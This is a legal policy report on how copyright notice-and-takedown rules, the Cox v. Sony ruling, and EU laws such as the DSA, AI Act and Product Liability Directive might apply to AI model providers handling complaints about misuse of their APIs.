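A host must register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints. A valid notice goes to that agent in writing, with a signature and contact details. It identifies the copyrighted work and the allegedly infringing material, with enough information for the host to find that material. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and affirm that the notice is accurate. The sender risks perjury only for falsely claiming to act for the copyright owner, not for carelessly alleging infringement.

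The host must then remove the material "expeditiously", a word the statute does not define, and promptly tell the user. The user can reply with a counter-notice, in which they swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give their name, address and telephone number, and accept the authority of a federal court. The host forwards this to the complainant and, unless the complainant sues, restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice. A host that follows these steps is protected from liability to both the complainant and the user. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice owes damages to those they injure.

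Hosts don't have to search for infringement. They lose protection if they ignore infringement they know about, but courts have required knowledge of specific material, not just a general awareness that users infringe copyright.

As a condition that applies to all four services, a company must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating "repeat infringers" in "appropriate circumstances". The statute explains neither phrase. Most of the services that Urban and colleagues interviewed gave users a strike for each notice and closed the account after too many. One suspended posting rights at the second notice. YouTube allowed three strikes and let users clear one by completing an online "copyright school" and going six months without another.

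Access providers have no duty to take anything down. Ochoa (2026) points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the copying is over by the time the complaint arrives. Access providers can only warn or disconnect the subscriber. In this respect they resemble model providers more than web hosts do.

### How often notices are wrong

Google and a few other companies send copies of the complaints they receive to a public archive called Lumen. Urban and colleagues had trained reviewers check a random sample of 1,826 removal requests by hand, drawn from more than 108 million in the archive from May to October 2013. About one in 25 targeted material that clearly wasn't the work in question. The British record industry's trade body, for example, complained about a song by Usher and targeted the film *House of Usher*. At that rate, about 4.5 million of the full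 set had the wrong target. In total, 28.4% of the sample was questionable, including requests with less clear-cut problems, such as vague identification or a possible fair use defense (which permits some copying for purposes like criticism).

In a second sample, of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, a much higher share, 70.2%, were questionable. One person sent more than half of the requests, all on improper grounds. Excluding that person's requests, 36.8% were questionable.

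These rates do not measure wrongful removals, because the study examined requests whether or not Google granted them, and a complaint that raises a fair use question may still be justified. Nearly all the requests in the main set concerned Google's web search, and most came from automated systems, so the rates may not carry over to other services or to the present. The true error rate could also be higher than the study found. Reviewers could not examine the material in 26% of the main sample because it was no longer available, and they generally gave the complainant the benefit of the doubt. Google helped fund the research but, according to the study, had no influence over the methods or results.

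The researchers' interviews with nearly three dozen online services and notice senders help explain why mistakes persist. Leaving infringing material up can expose a company to damages of up to $150,000 per work, while removing lawful material costs it almost nothing. Most services said they removed material when in doubt, and four removed everything they received a complaint about. One service with a careful review process described rejecting a notice as "betting the company".

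Counter-notices rarely correct these mistakes. Only one respondent received more than a handful a year. A rightsholder that had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices over two years received seven counter-notices. Two resulted from its own administrative errors, and five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that knew it would not sue them there. Ordinary users were often too frightened to reply. A counter-notice also gives the complainant the user's address, and one service described allegedly abusive ex-husbands filing copyright complaints to find out where their former wives lived.

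### Cox v. Sony

In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent more than 163,000 infringement notices to Cox Communications, an American internet access provider. The firm MarkMonitor had identified the connections that were sharing songs through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests and ended, in theory, with termination. According to Ochoa, Cox terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement during those two years and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) recounts the labels' argument that Cox knowingly kept infringers online for their subscription revenue.

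Cox could not rely on Section 512, because an appeals court had held in another case that the company had not reasonably implemented a repeat-infringer policy. In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for willful infringement and awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, a total of $1 billion.

The verdict rested on two kinds of secondary liability. Contributory infringement is the copyright counterpart of aiding and abetting. Vicarious liability applies when a company can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it, even without knowing about it. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious claim because subscribers paid Cox a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. It upheld the contributory claim because Cox had traced repeat infringement to particular accounts and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue. The court ordered a new trial on damages.

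On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the contributory ruling as well. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) sets out the new rule. A provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement, and a copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways:

1. The provider induced the infringement. Grokster, a file-sharing company that lost in the Supreme Court in 2005, had marketed its software to former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service.
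2. The provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. The makers of the Betamax video recorder won on this point in 1984, because people could lawfully record television programs to watch later.

Cox had done neither, because it had discouraged infringement through warnings and suspensions, and internet access has plenty of lawful uses. The labels objected that Section 512 would be pointless if providers had no duty to disconnect repeat infringers. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, answered that Section 512 only creates defenses, so failing to meet its conditions costs a company a defense but does not by itself make it liable.

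For more than 50 years, lower courts had asked instead whether a defendant knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. Cotropia and Gibson (2026) complain in *Getting Online Copyright Right* that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'". Ochoa objects that the maker of a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer after the sale, whereas Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could end it. A model provider, unlike a gun maker, also has a continuing relationship with its customers and can end it.

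Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law unnecessarily. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting, the doctrine in *Taamneh*, as a third route to liability. Under that doctrine, courts can sometimes infer intent when a defendant helps despite knowing that its help is substantially certain to produce a wrong. She thought Cox knew too little to support that inference. After three notices about a family's connection, Cox might expect more infringement there, but it could not tell which member of the household was responsible, or whether a neighbor had the Wi-Fi password. It was even less able to tell who was infringing on connections serving university housing, hospitals or smaller access providers.

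The ruling quickly ended other cases. In 2022 a Texas jury had ordered Grande Communications, another access provider, to pay $46.8 million over 1,403 recordings. The Fifth Circuit upheld liability in 2024 but threw out the damages. On April 6, 2026, the Supreme Court vacated that judgment and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Cox*. Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away* reports that the labels have given up on the merits, leaving the two sides to argue over who pays about $4 million that Grande says it spent on an appeal bond. The labels also dropped their suits against Verizon and Altice.

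### Is there still a reason to obey notices?

Justice Sotomayor thinks that access providers no longer face any realistic prospect of secondary liability, whatever they know about their users, and that the majority has made the safe harbor obsolete. This seems right for companies like Cox. If charging a flat fee also defeats a claim of vicarious liability, as the Fourth Circuit held, a provider could abandon its strike policy with little legal risk.

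Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* (2026) gives the opposite answer and expects most service providers to keep following the DMCA's requirements as an extra layer of protection. Ochoa explains that hosts in particular should do so because they store infringing copies on their own servers, so a copyright owner may be able to sue them for direct infringement, which requires neither knowledge nor intent. Vicarious claims also survive *Cox*, and Section 512 protects a compliant host against both kinds of claim.

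The two answers are compatible because they concern different services, and a model provider has some features of each. On contributory infringement, its position is much like Cox's. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, so a provider is not liable merely for ignoring a notice about a customer who copies novels. Banner Witcoff (2026) expects providers whose models run inside other companies' apps to argue also that they can see little of the end users.

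A model provider may be more exposed to direct infringement claims than a host, because if its model outputs a song's lyrics, the provider's own servers have produced the copy. Section 512 probably doesn't protect the provider, since a model's answer fits none of the four services it covers. Access providers are protected only if they pass material along unchanged, and hosts are protected for material that users store. A model provider might claim the hosting protection for files its customers upload, or the search protection for links in an answer, but neither covers newly generated text.

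The owner of the song therefore has leverage, although the complaint has no formal status under Section 512. If a court holds the provider directly liable, a record of ignored complaints could help show that the infringement was willful, which raises the maximum damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. Pricing may also help a claim of vicarious liability. API customers usually pay by volume, so each infringing request earns the provider money, whereas Cox earned the same fee whether or not its subscribers infringed. That might still not be enough, since the Fourth Circuit wanted evidence that the opportunity to infringe had attracted customers or led them to pay more.

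Music publishers' lawsuits against Anthropic show how much *Cox* has changed the contributory claim. A federal court first dismissed their secondary claims because, as Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains, the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask Claude for lyrics. Later in 2025, the court let amended claims proceed on allegations that Anthropic knowingly allowed such outputs and benefited from them. After *Cox*, knowledge alone no longer establishes contributory liability. In a newer suit, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court’s decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026), the publishers moved their contributory claim from the company to two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, probably to focus on their intent. The publishers also withdrew a vicarious claim but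 can bring it again, according to the music-business site AI Musicpreneur.

Other plaintiffs are trying to fit their claims to the two remaining routes to liability. News publishers want to allege that Microsoft "tailored" its systems to help OpenAI infringe. Film studios suing the image generator Midjourney argue that *Cox* still allows claims for intentionally promoting infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. Defendants are also contesting direct liability. Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports that the search company Perplexity argues it cannot be liable for automated answers to users' prompts.

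### A notice procedure for an API

A model provider cannot recall an answer it has sent, so a complaint has to identify something that can cause more harm later, whether an account, an app, or a kind of output that the model will produce again. Section 512's sequence of notice, response and appeal still makes sense, but accounts, apps and kinds of output each need their own version of it.

| Target | Valid notice | Response | Appeal |
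|---|---|---|---|
| Account | A copy of the output, with the time and place of discovery; a request number or part of the API key, if known | Save the relevant logs and look for a match; replace a stolen key; warn, restrict or suspend an abuser | The account holder sees the reasons and gets a second reviewer |
| App | The app's name and web address, steps that reproduce the abuse, and any evidence of which model it uses | Give the developer a deadline to block the user or fix the app; cut off an app built for abuse at once | The developer disputes the evidence or shows that the fix works |
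| Recurring output | The model, the prompts, the number of attempts and successes, and the person or work affected | Reproduce the problem, change the model or add a filter, and report the result | Customers challenge wrongful refusals; the provider reviews the filter on a set date |

Every notice should also describe the harm, give contact details and include a good-faith statement. Someone reporting CSAM should say where it is and never attach it, because sending such images is a crime.

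Complaints about accounts are difficult because the victim seldom knows which account is responsible. A pensioner who receives a scam letter cannot see the API key behind it, although a security researcher might find a key inside malware. The provider would usually have to search its logs for the text. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs for 30 days by default, so a provider should preserve the relevant logs as soon as a plausible complaint arrives. If the customer has a zero-retention agreement, or a reseller has altered the text, the search may find nothing even though the complaint is true.

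A match shows that the account produced the text, but the account holder may still be innocent. A threatening letter could be part of a novel, or a thief could have used the key, so the reviewer needs to check the surrounding requests before deciding. For the same reason, only confirmed abuse should count as a strike. Nearly every service that Urban and colleagues interviewed had stories of people gaming the copyright system, including to harass competitors. If accusations alone counted as strikes, a company could get a rival's account closed with a few emails. Honest complainants also make mistakes. An error rate of one in 25 may be tolerable when each error removes a search result, but it is far too high when each error closes an account that a whole business depends on.

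Section 512's timetable would also be too slow. One service told the researchers that the 10 to 14 days before restoration were "an eternity on the Internet". A provider should restore access as soon as a reviewer finds a mistake. For less serious complaints, it should hear from the customer before suspending the account. If the account seems to be breaking into a hospital's network, the provider should suspend it first and hear the appeal the same day. In either case, the provider should not share the customer's reply with the complainant, who should need a court order to get the customer's name and address.

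An app with many users raises the problem that Sotomayor saw in shared internet connections. Fifty complaints about an app with a million users may reflect well on it, while five about an app with twenty users probably do not. Unless the developer sends safety identifiers, the provider has to pass the complaint to the developer and watch what happens. A routing company should have to forward complaints in the same way, and a reseller that cannot or will not trace its customers should lose access. *Cox*'s idea of a tailored service is useful here, whatever its merits in copyright law. An app that exists to undress women in photographs has no innocent use worth preserving, so its developer should get no grace period. Before ending access to an ordinary app, the provider should make sure its users get some warning, because most of them will have done nothing wrong.

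Complaints about recurring outputs are the easiest to check. If a model reproduces a musician's lyrics or generates false claims of misconduct about a professor, both the person affected and the provider can test it directly. Because a model's answers vary, the notice should say how many attempts produced the result. The remedy is harder because it applies to every customer. A filter that blocks the professor's name would also block accurate biographies, and one that blocks the lyrics might stop a critic from quoting a line.

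Copyright lawyers call a duty to stop material from reappearing "staydown". Urban and colleagues found that some large services do this voluntarily, but recommend against making it compulsory, partly because smaller companies could not afford it. An API offers no milder remedy for this kind of complaint, so a provider should test each filter on innocent requests before using it. Customers blocked by a filter will not be notified of the original complaint, so they can appeal only if the error message says that a filter caused the refusal and explains how to challenge it.

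Providers will need a way to handle false complaints, since damages for misrepresentation rarely deter them. The services in the study often gave extra scrutiny to first-time senders, who in their experience sent the worst notices. This would work badly for sexual images or impersonation, where most genuine victims have never filed a complaint. It would be fairer to help first-time senders fill in missing details and to reserve penalties for senders with a record of bad notices.

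### Why *Cox* does not settle fraud, hacking or sexual images

Thomas based his rule on the Copyright Act, the Court's earlier copyright cases and copyright's similarity to patent law. People harmed by fraud, hacking or sexual images will usually sue under other laws, often state laws, and may claim negligence, which does not require intent. Goodyear notes that separate notice systems developed for copyright and trademarks because Section 230 does not apply to them. If Section 230 doesn't protect a model's output either, victims of other wrongs could sue a model provider under laws that have neither *Cox*'s narrow test nor Section 512's procedure.

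For aiding and abetting claims in those cases, Sotomayor's opinion is probably a better guide than the majority's, because she applied the general doctrine. Suppose a provider has confirmed that an account's only user writes phishing emails all day, and the provider keeps answering the requests. The provider knows far more than Cox knew about any household, and a court could more easily infer that it meant to help. If the account belongs to an app with thousands of users and no safety identifiers, the provider's knowledge is much closer to Cox's.

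Trademark and copyright law differ on when a supplier is liable for its customers' infringement. In *Inwood v. Ives*, a 1982 trademark case, the Supreme Court said that a supplier is liable if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. The Court has now rejected almost the same standard for copyright, and Ochoa expects trademark defendants to challenge *Inwood*. Until they succeed, a bank whose name and logo appear in fake emails might have a stronger claim against a model provider than a record label would.

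A reviewer can often check a copyright complaint by comparing two works, but the same code may be an attack or an authorized security test, depending on whether the target system's owner agreed to it. A provider should therefore normally ask the customer for proof of authorization before closing the account. Consent also determines whether many sexual images of adults are lawful, and a reviewer cannot tell from the image whether it was given. In these cases, the provider should accept a credible statement from the person shown that they did not consent and block further images immediately, because delay could harm the victim greatly, while a mistaken block would do the customer little harm.

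## The EU's conditional protection for hosts and its rules for AI models

Section 512 protects a host that acts on complaints, but only against copyright claims. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, gives hosts similar conditional protection for almost every kind of illegal material, from counterfeit handbags to terrorist propaganda. It also sets rules for how intermediaries must treat complaints and the customers they concern. A model provider covered by the Act would have both the protection and the duties. For a provider outside it, the relevant rules are in national law, the EU's AI Act and a new law on defective products.

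### What the Digital Services Act requires

Articles 4 to 6 protect three kinds of service:

- A "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider, is not liable for what it transmits, provided it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or alter the information.
- A caching service can keep temporary copies to speed up delivery, but must delete a copy once it learns that the original has gone.
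- A host is not liable for material its customers store if it does not know the material is illegal. Against a claim for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it finds out, it must act "expeditiously".

Courts can still order a protected company to stop or prevent a particular violation. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), for example, that a court may order Facebook to remove posts equivalent to one already found defamatory. But under Article 8, no authority may require an intermediary to monitor everything on its service or to go looking for illegal activity. Such a duty would mean scanning the communications of millions of innocent people, and a company liable for whatever it missed would delete too much. Under Article 7, a company does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content,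 which addresses part of the problem Prodigy faced in the United States.

The rest of the Act gives some types of service more duties than others. A marketplace, for example, has all the duties in the first four rows below.

| Type of service | Example | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Any intermediary | Internet access provider | Contact point, clear terms of use, transparency reports |
| Host | Web host, cloud storage | Notice procedure (Article 16), reasons for restrictions (17), reports of suspected crimes that threaten life or safety (18) |
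| Online platform, which also spreads users' material to the public | Social network | Internal appeals (20), priority for trusted flaggers (22), suspension of repeat abusers (23) |
| Marketplace where consumers buy from traders | Shopping site | Checks on traders (30) |
| Very large platform or search engine | At least 45 million monthly EU users | Risk assessments, audits, data access for researchers |

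Anyone can send a host a notice under Article 16. The notice should explain why the material is illegal, give its exact location (usually a web address), and include the sender's name, email address and a statement of good faith. People reporting CSAM can stay anonymous. If a careful host could tell from the notice that the material is illegal, without a detailed legal examination, the law treats the host as knowing about it. The host then decides for itself what to do and tells the sender. If it removes something or suspends an account, Article 17 requires it to give the customer specific reasons, including whether software made the decision.

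On a platform, the customer also has at least six months to appeal free of charge, and staff must supervise the decision. A trusted flagger is an organization that a national regulator has approved for its expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms. Platforms must deal with its notices first, though they don't have to agree with them. The regulator can withdraw the status if too many notices are poor, which seems a better way to discourage bad complaints than the American perjury warning.

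Article 23 is also more precise than the American rule on repeat infringers. A platform must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. It must consider the number of violations, their share of the user's posts, their seriousness and, where possible, the user's intent. Article 23 also requires platforms to stop processing complaints from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones.

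Marketplaces have to know more about their customers than other hosts do. Under Article 30, a trader must supply its contact details, identification, payment account details and any trade registration number before it can sell to consumers. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check this information, for instance against free official databases, and must suspend a trader who does not correct false information.

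A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A breach does not by itself remove the company's protection from liability, but ignoring a good notice may lead to both a fine and the loss of that protection.

### Is a model API an intermediary service?

The definition of hosting is the first difficulty for model providers. Feng, in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, points out that a host stores information "provided by, and at the request of," a user. The user neither provides a model's answer nor asks the provider to store it. The Act's preamble also denies protection for information that comes from the service itself. The conduit rule fits no better, because a company that generates the answer has selected the information it sends.

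The case for including APIs is strongest if the service is divided into parts, as the Digital Services Act allows. Customers upload files, keep conversation histories and store models they have fine-tuned. If a customer uses an account to store stolen passwords or illegal images, the provider looks like any other cloud host and should receive the same protection. EU lawmakers also expected some AI products to be intermediaries. The preamble to the AI Act gives the example of a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer.

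There is also a policy argument for treating model providers like hosts, since a provider with ten million requests a day cannot vet everything its customers do. The analogy is imperfect because a provider can train its model to refuse requests, an option a host does not have with its customers. As with Section 230, the analogy is strongest where the user supplied the illegal part.

On the current text, Feng's view seems right for newly generated output, and the hosting argument seems right for stored files. The hosting rules would then not cover most of the abuse that matters here. If an API is not a hosting service, a developer whose account the provider closes by mistake has no right under Article 17 to be told why. Article 8 would also not stop a government from ordering the provider to scan every prompt, though the EU's protections for privacy and free expression would still limit such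 an order.

Even if a model provider had full host status, the rules on appeals, trusted flaggers and repeat abusers would not normally apply to its API. They cover only platforms that spread material to the public, whereas an API normally returns an answer to one customer. If the tutoring company from the first section published that answer on a forum, the forum would be the platform.

Article 16 would also need adapting, because a model's answer has no web address to report. A notice would have to identify the text itself, as in the API procedure outlined earlier.

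### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These duties include assessing and reducing the service's risks related to illegal content, minors, mental health, elections and public security.

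The decision rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, far above the 45 million threshold. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because most people use the chat interface without necessarily searching the web. It is still undecided whether the chat function will ever have its own designation. OpenAI might have to assess the chat function's risks anyway, because the Act covers risks from a designated service's "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine are not neutral about the result, since they had argued for classifying ChatGPT as a search engine three years earlier, but they are careful not to overstate its scope.

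The designation does not cover an independent company's app just because the app sends requests to an OpenAI model. Treating the API as a related system would be hard to justify where the app has nothing to do with ChatGPT's search. Snapchat may be a better comparison, since the Commission designated it for its social network but not for its messaging service.

The designation does not give OpenAI a safe harbor either. The DSA defines search engines and regulates the largest ones, but does not specify which of the three liability protections, if any, covers them. Lawmakers left courts to decide that case by case. A company can therefore have a search engine's duties and still be liable for what its AI writes.

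### Munich: Google is responsible for its AI's statements

The best-known ruling on that question came from a Munich regional court on May 28, 2026. A publishing group and one of its subsidiaries had complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. When someone searched for the group's shop together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested, the summary stated that there were signs of fraud. The summary, which was based mainly on a law firm's warning about a different company, described subscription traps and frequent name changes and included advice on what to do.

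The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 produced much the same accusations. On February 24, Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the summary had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

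In LG München I (2026), the court held that the summaries were Google's own statements and that Article 6 did not protect them. Its main reasons were these:

- The AI had answered in its own words and with its own structure, instead of listing results.
- It had made accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Google alone controlled the AI and its algorithms, and could compare the summary with its sources.
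- People could use a search engine perfectly well without the summaries, so the special leniency that German courts give to search engines was not needed.

Google argued that readers knew the text was a summary and could follow the links. The court rejected this argument. A newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, and a summary that readers have to check for themselves would not be very useful. The court also worried about leaving a gap in the law, because the websites had never made the accusations and the publishers had nobody else to sue.

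The court issued an interim injunction ordering Google to stop making most of the disputed statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law allows an injunction against whoever causes the harm, without proof of fault, so the order does not mean that Google would owe damages for every mistake. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported that Google announced on June 12 that it would appeal, describing the errors as "specific and narrow".

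The judgment leaves more room for a notice-based rule than its conclusion suggests. The court said one might consider requiring a company to check an AI statement only after somebody complains, but it did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, the limit German law sets for ordinary search results, because Google could check its own text against its sources without contacting anyone. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) notes that this may matter more than the question of authorship for companies designing a complaints process.

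### Berlin, Hamm and the difference an API makes

Four days later, a Berlin regional court reached the opposite conclusion about whose speech the AI text was. A perfume company had sued because Google's AI tools, when asked for "fragrance twins" of famous perfumes, listed cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. The court rejected the claim in LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026). It regarded the AI text as a new format for search results that users understand as a summary of other people's pages. In its view, Google provided the technical conditions but did not steer the content.

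The rulings conflict partly because the courts applied different laws. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, which is harder to show than having caused a false statement. The facts also differed, because sellers really had compared their products to the famous perfumes, whereas Google's AI had invented the Munich accusations. The perfume company had also made clear that it was not suing over a failure to act after notice. Still, the courts disagree on the basic question of whether control over an algorithm makes a company responsible for its output. The Munich court held Google responsible for the text on that ground, while the Berlin court found the same kind of control insufficient.

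Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every answer as the provider's own statement would encourage overly restrictive moderation. It finds support in the EU's voluntary code on labeling AI-generated content, which does not assume that providers author everything their models write. This is weak evidence, because a transparency code need not settle authorship. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the false statement in the Munich case ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

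Neither case involved a criminal using an API, and the Munich reasoning applies only partly to that situation. Readers saw Google's summary on Google's page, but someone who receives a fake bank letter sees the bank's logo and doesn't know which model wrote it, so they can hardly take the letter for the provider's statement. The victim can also sue the fraudster, at least in theory, which leaves less of a gap in liability for the court to fill. But the provider controls its algorithm just as Google does, and if its model cites no web pages, the provider cannot use the Berlin argument that the model only summarizes them.

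When a chatbot runs on a company's own website, that company is a more natural defendant than the model's provider. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes a ruling by the appeal court in Hamm on May 12, 2026, which was not yet final. A chatbot run by a cosmetic surgery clinic had told users that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles that neither doctor held, and the court ordered the clinic to stop. In such cases the downstream developer or its business customer may have to answer for the output before anyone pursues the model's provider.

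### Feng's alternative: a duty of care after notice

Feng, a doctoral researcher in Munich, had proposed a different rule before any of these decisions. Feng argues that German courts should ask whether the provider negligently failed to prevent harm it could control. In Feng's view, they shouldn't treat the provider as having committed the wrong directly, because the system produces the output and the provider does not foresee it. The proposal covers copyright and personality rights, which include reputation and privacy, but not fraud or hacking.

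Under this rule, the main trigger is knowledge of a specific violation, not general knowledge that some users generate illegal material. A person, not just software, must know that the output is illegal, or the illegality must be clear enough that the provider should have seen it. The provider must then stop that output and substantially similar ones from appearing again. Voluntary monitoring should not by itself count as knowledge, so a company that monitors would be no worse off than one that doesn't.

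Germany's highest civil court had already ruled in 2013 that Google's autocomplete suggestions were Google's own content, but that Google had to act only once it knew of a violation. Feng criticizes a later ruling by a court in Kiel, which held an automated business-information site directly liable without such knowledge. Under that approach, a provider would have to check every output, which Feng considers technically impractical and too expensive.

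The most original and most doubtful part of the proposal is that it gives companies different duties depending on their place in the supply chain. A public chatbot would have to respond to notices from victims and trusted flaggers. A downstream developer would have to add filters once it knew of a violation. An application with a high risk of infringement might have to search for problems without waiting for a complaint. Feng's example is a Chinese image platform where users trained and shared add-ons that reliably produced the character Ultraman.

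But a provider that sells its model to businesses would generally have no duty to act on a violation, even after a victim reported it. Feng reasons that business customers decide how to use the model, understand the risks of their own sector and can settle responsibility by contract. This makes sense for a hospital software company with a compliance department, but little sense for a shadow reseller that hides its customers or a thief with a stolen key. In those cases no responsible business stands between the provider and the abuser, and only the provider can cut off access. Exempting the provider after a clear warning would therefore protect its inaction where a remedy is most needed.

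The exemption could be kept in a narrower form. A provider might pass a complaint to a developer that the provider can identify and has reason to trust, and step in only if the developer fails to act. That would preserve most of Feng's division of labor without applying the exemption to every business account.

### The AI Act's duties on misuse

The AI Act applies to model providers whether or not they are intermediaries. It uses "provider" for the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A cloud company that only sells access to another firm's unmodified model may therefore be a model provider in this report's sense without having the Act's duties for providers.

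Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Developers must keep technical documentation, tell downstream companies what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The information given to downstream companies could help the tutoring company choose suitable filters, but Article 53 does not require anyone to investigate a complaint about a scam.

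Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

Theft of the model itself clearly falls under the last of these. It is less clear that the theft of one customer's API key does, though it may be a sign of a wider security problem.

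Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act has relatively little on malicious misuse, while the accompanying Code of Practice requires extensive measures against it. The Commission published the Code in July 2025. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it have an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Possible safeguards include filtering prompts and answers, training a model to refuse, and opening API access first to vetted users. Signatories also commit to watching for new risks after release.

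Signatories must report serious incidents involving a model to regulators. They have two days to report a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports may prevent further attacks, but they do not compensate victims.

Because the rules focus on large-scale danger, a provider may have to plan for someone using its model to attack a power grid, yet have no specific duty under Article 55 to respond when a pensioner reports a fraudulent letter. The Code's copyright chapter asks signatories to provide a contact point for copyright owners and handle their complaints. There is no obvious reason to offer a complaints channel to copyright owners but not to people depicted in fake sexual images.

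The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2, 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has delayed the separate duties for high-risk uses, such as education and the justice system, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The delay doesn't affect Articles 53 and 55.

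Breaking the AI Act does not automatically make a company liable to a victim either. Feng would let national courts use the Act's duties as a guide to what a careful provider does, but not as a complete standard, because a provider might comply and still be careless in a particular case.

### Product liability, and a directive the EU abandoned

The new Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability for defective products, may help victims more directly. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The directive explicitly counts software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, so selling a model through an API does not exempt it. A company whose model becomes part of another firm's product can also be liable as the maker of a defective component.

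The directive's main limit is the type of harm it covers. Individuals can claim for death, personal injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Suppose malware written with a model deletes a family's photographs and shuts down a hospital. The family and an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover its own business losses. A pensioner who transfers money to a scammer probably has no claim either, because financial loss alone is not one of the listed kinds of damage.

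Feng notes that the directive does not cover violations of copyright or personality rights, so it excludes false accusations. Whether it covers fake sexual images is less clear, because it counts medically recognized psychological harm as personal injury. Someone who became seriously ill after such an image spread might try to claim for the illness instead of the insult to their dignity.

Victims would still have to show that the product was defective. Feng argues that an output is not itself a product, so the claim would have to concern the model or the app, for example because it lacked reasonable safeguards. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given how others will foreseeably use it. A provider will say that a kitchen knife is not defective just because someone can use it to stab a person. The victim can reply that a model, unlike a knife, can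 refuse a request, and that competing models refused the same one. That reply is good but untested, and it is weaker if the user spent days getting around sensible safeguards.

If the court finds a defect that contributed to the injury, the criminal's role does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The directive also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, which could matter greatly to a victim who needs the provider's logs, if the provider kept any. In difficult technical cases, courts can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

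For other kinds of harm, the EU had planned an AI Liability Directive, which would still have required fault but made causation easier to prove. If a provider had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The defrauded pensioner must therefore rely on national negligence law, with its ordinary burden of proof.

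## Customer identity checks in banking, cloud computing and AI

The EU requires online marketplaces to check who their traders are, but neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act requires model providers to check who their API customers are. Banks have had to check their customers' identities for decades. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a bank must find out who a customer is and what the account is for, and then monitor whether the account is used for that purpose. In January 2024 the US government proposed a lighter version for cloud computing companies, and some model providers have since adopted their own identity checks.

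### What a bank has to do

Suppose a furniture importer asks an American bank for an account. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later rules, the bank goes through five steps:

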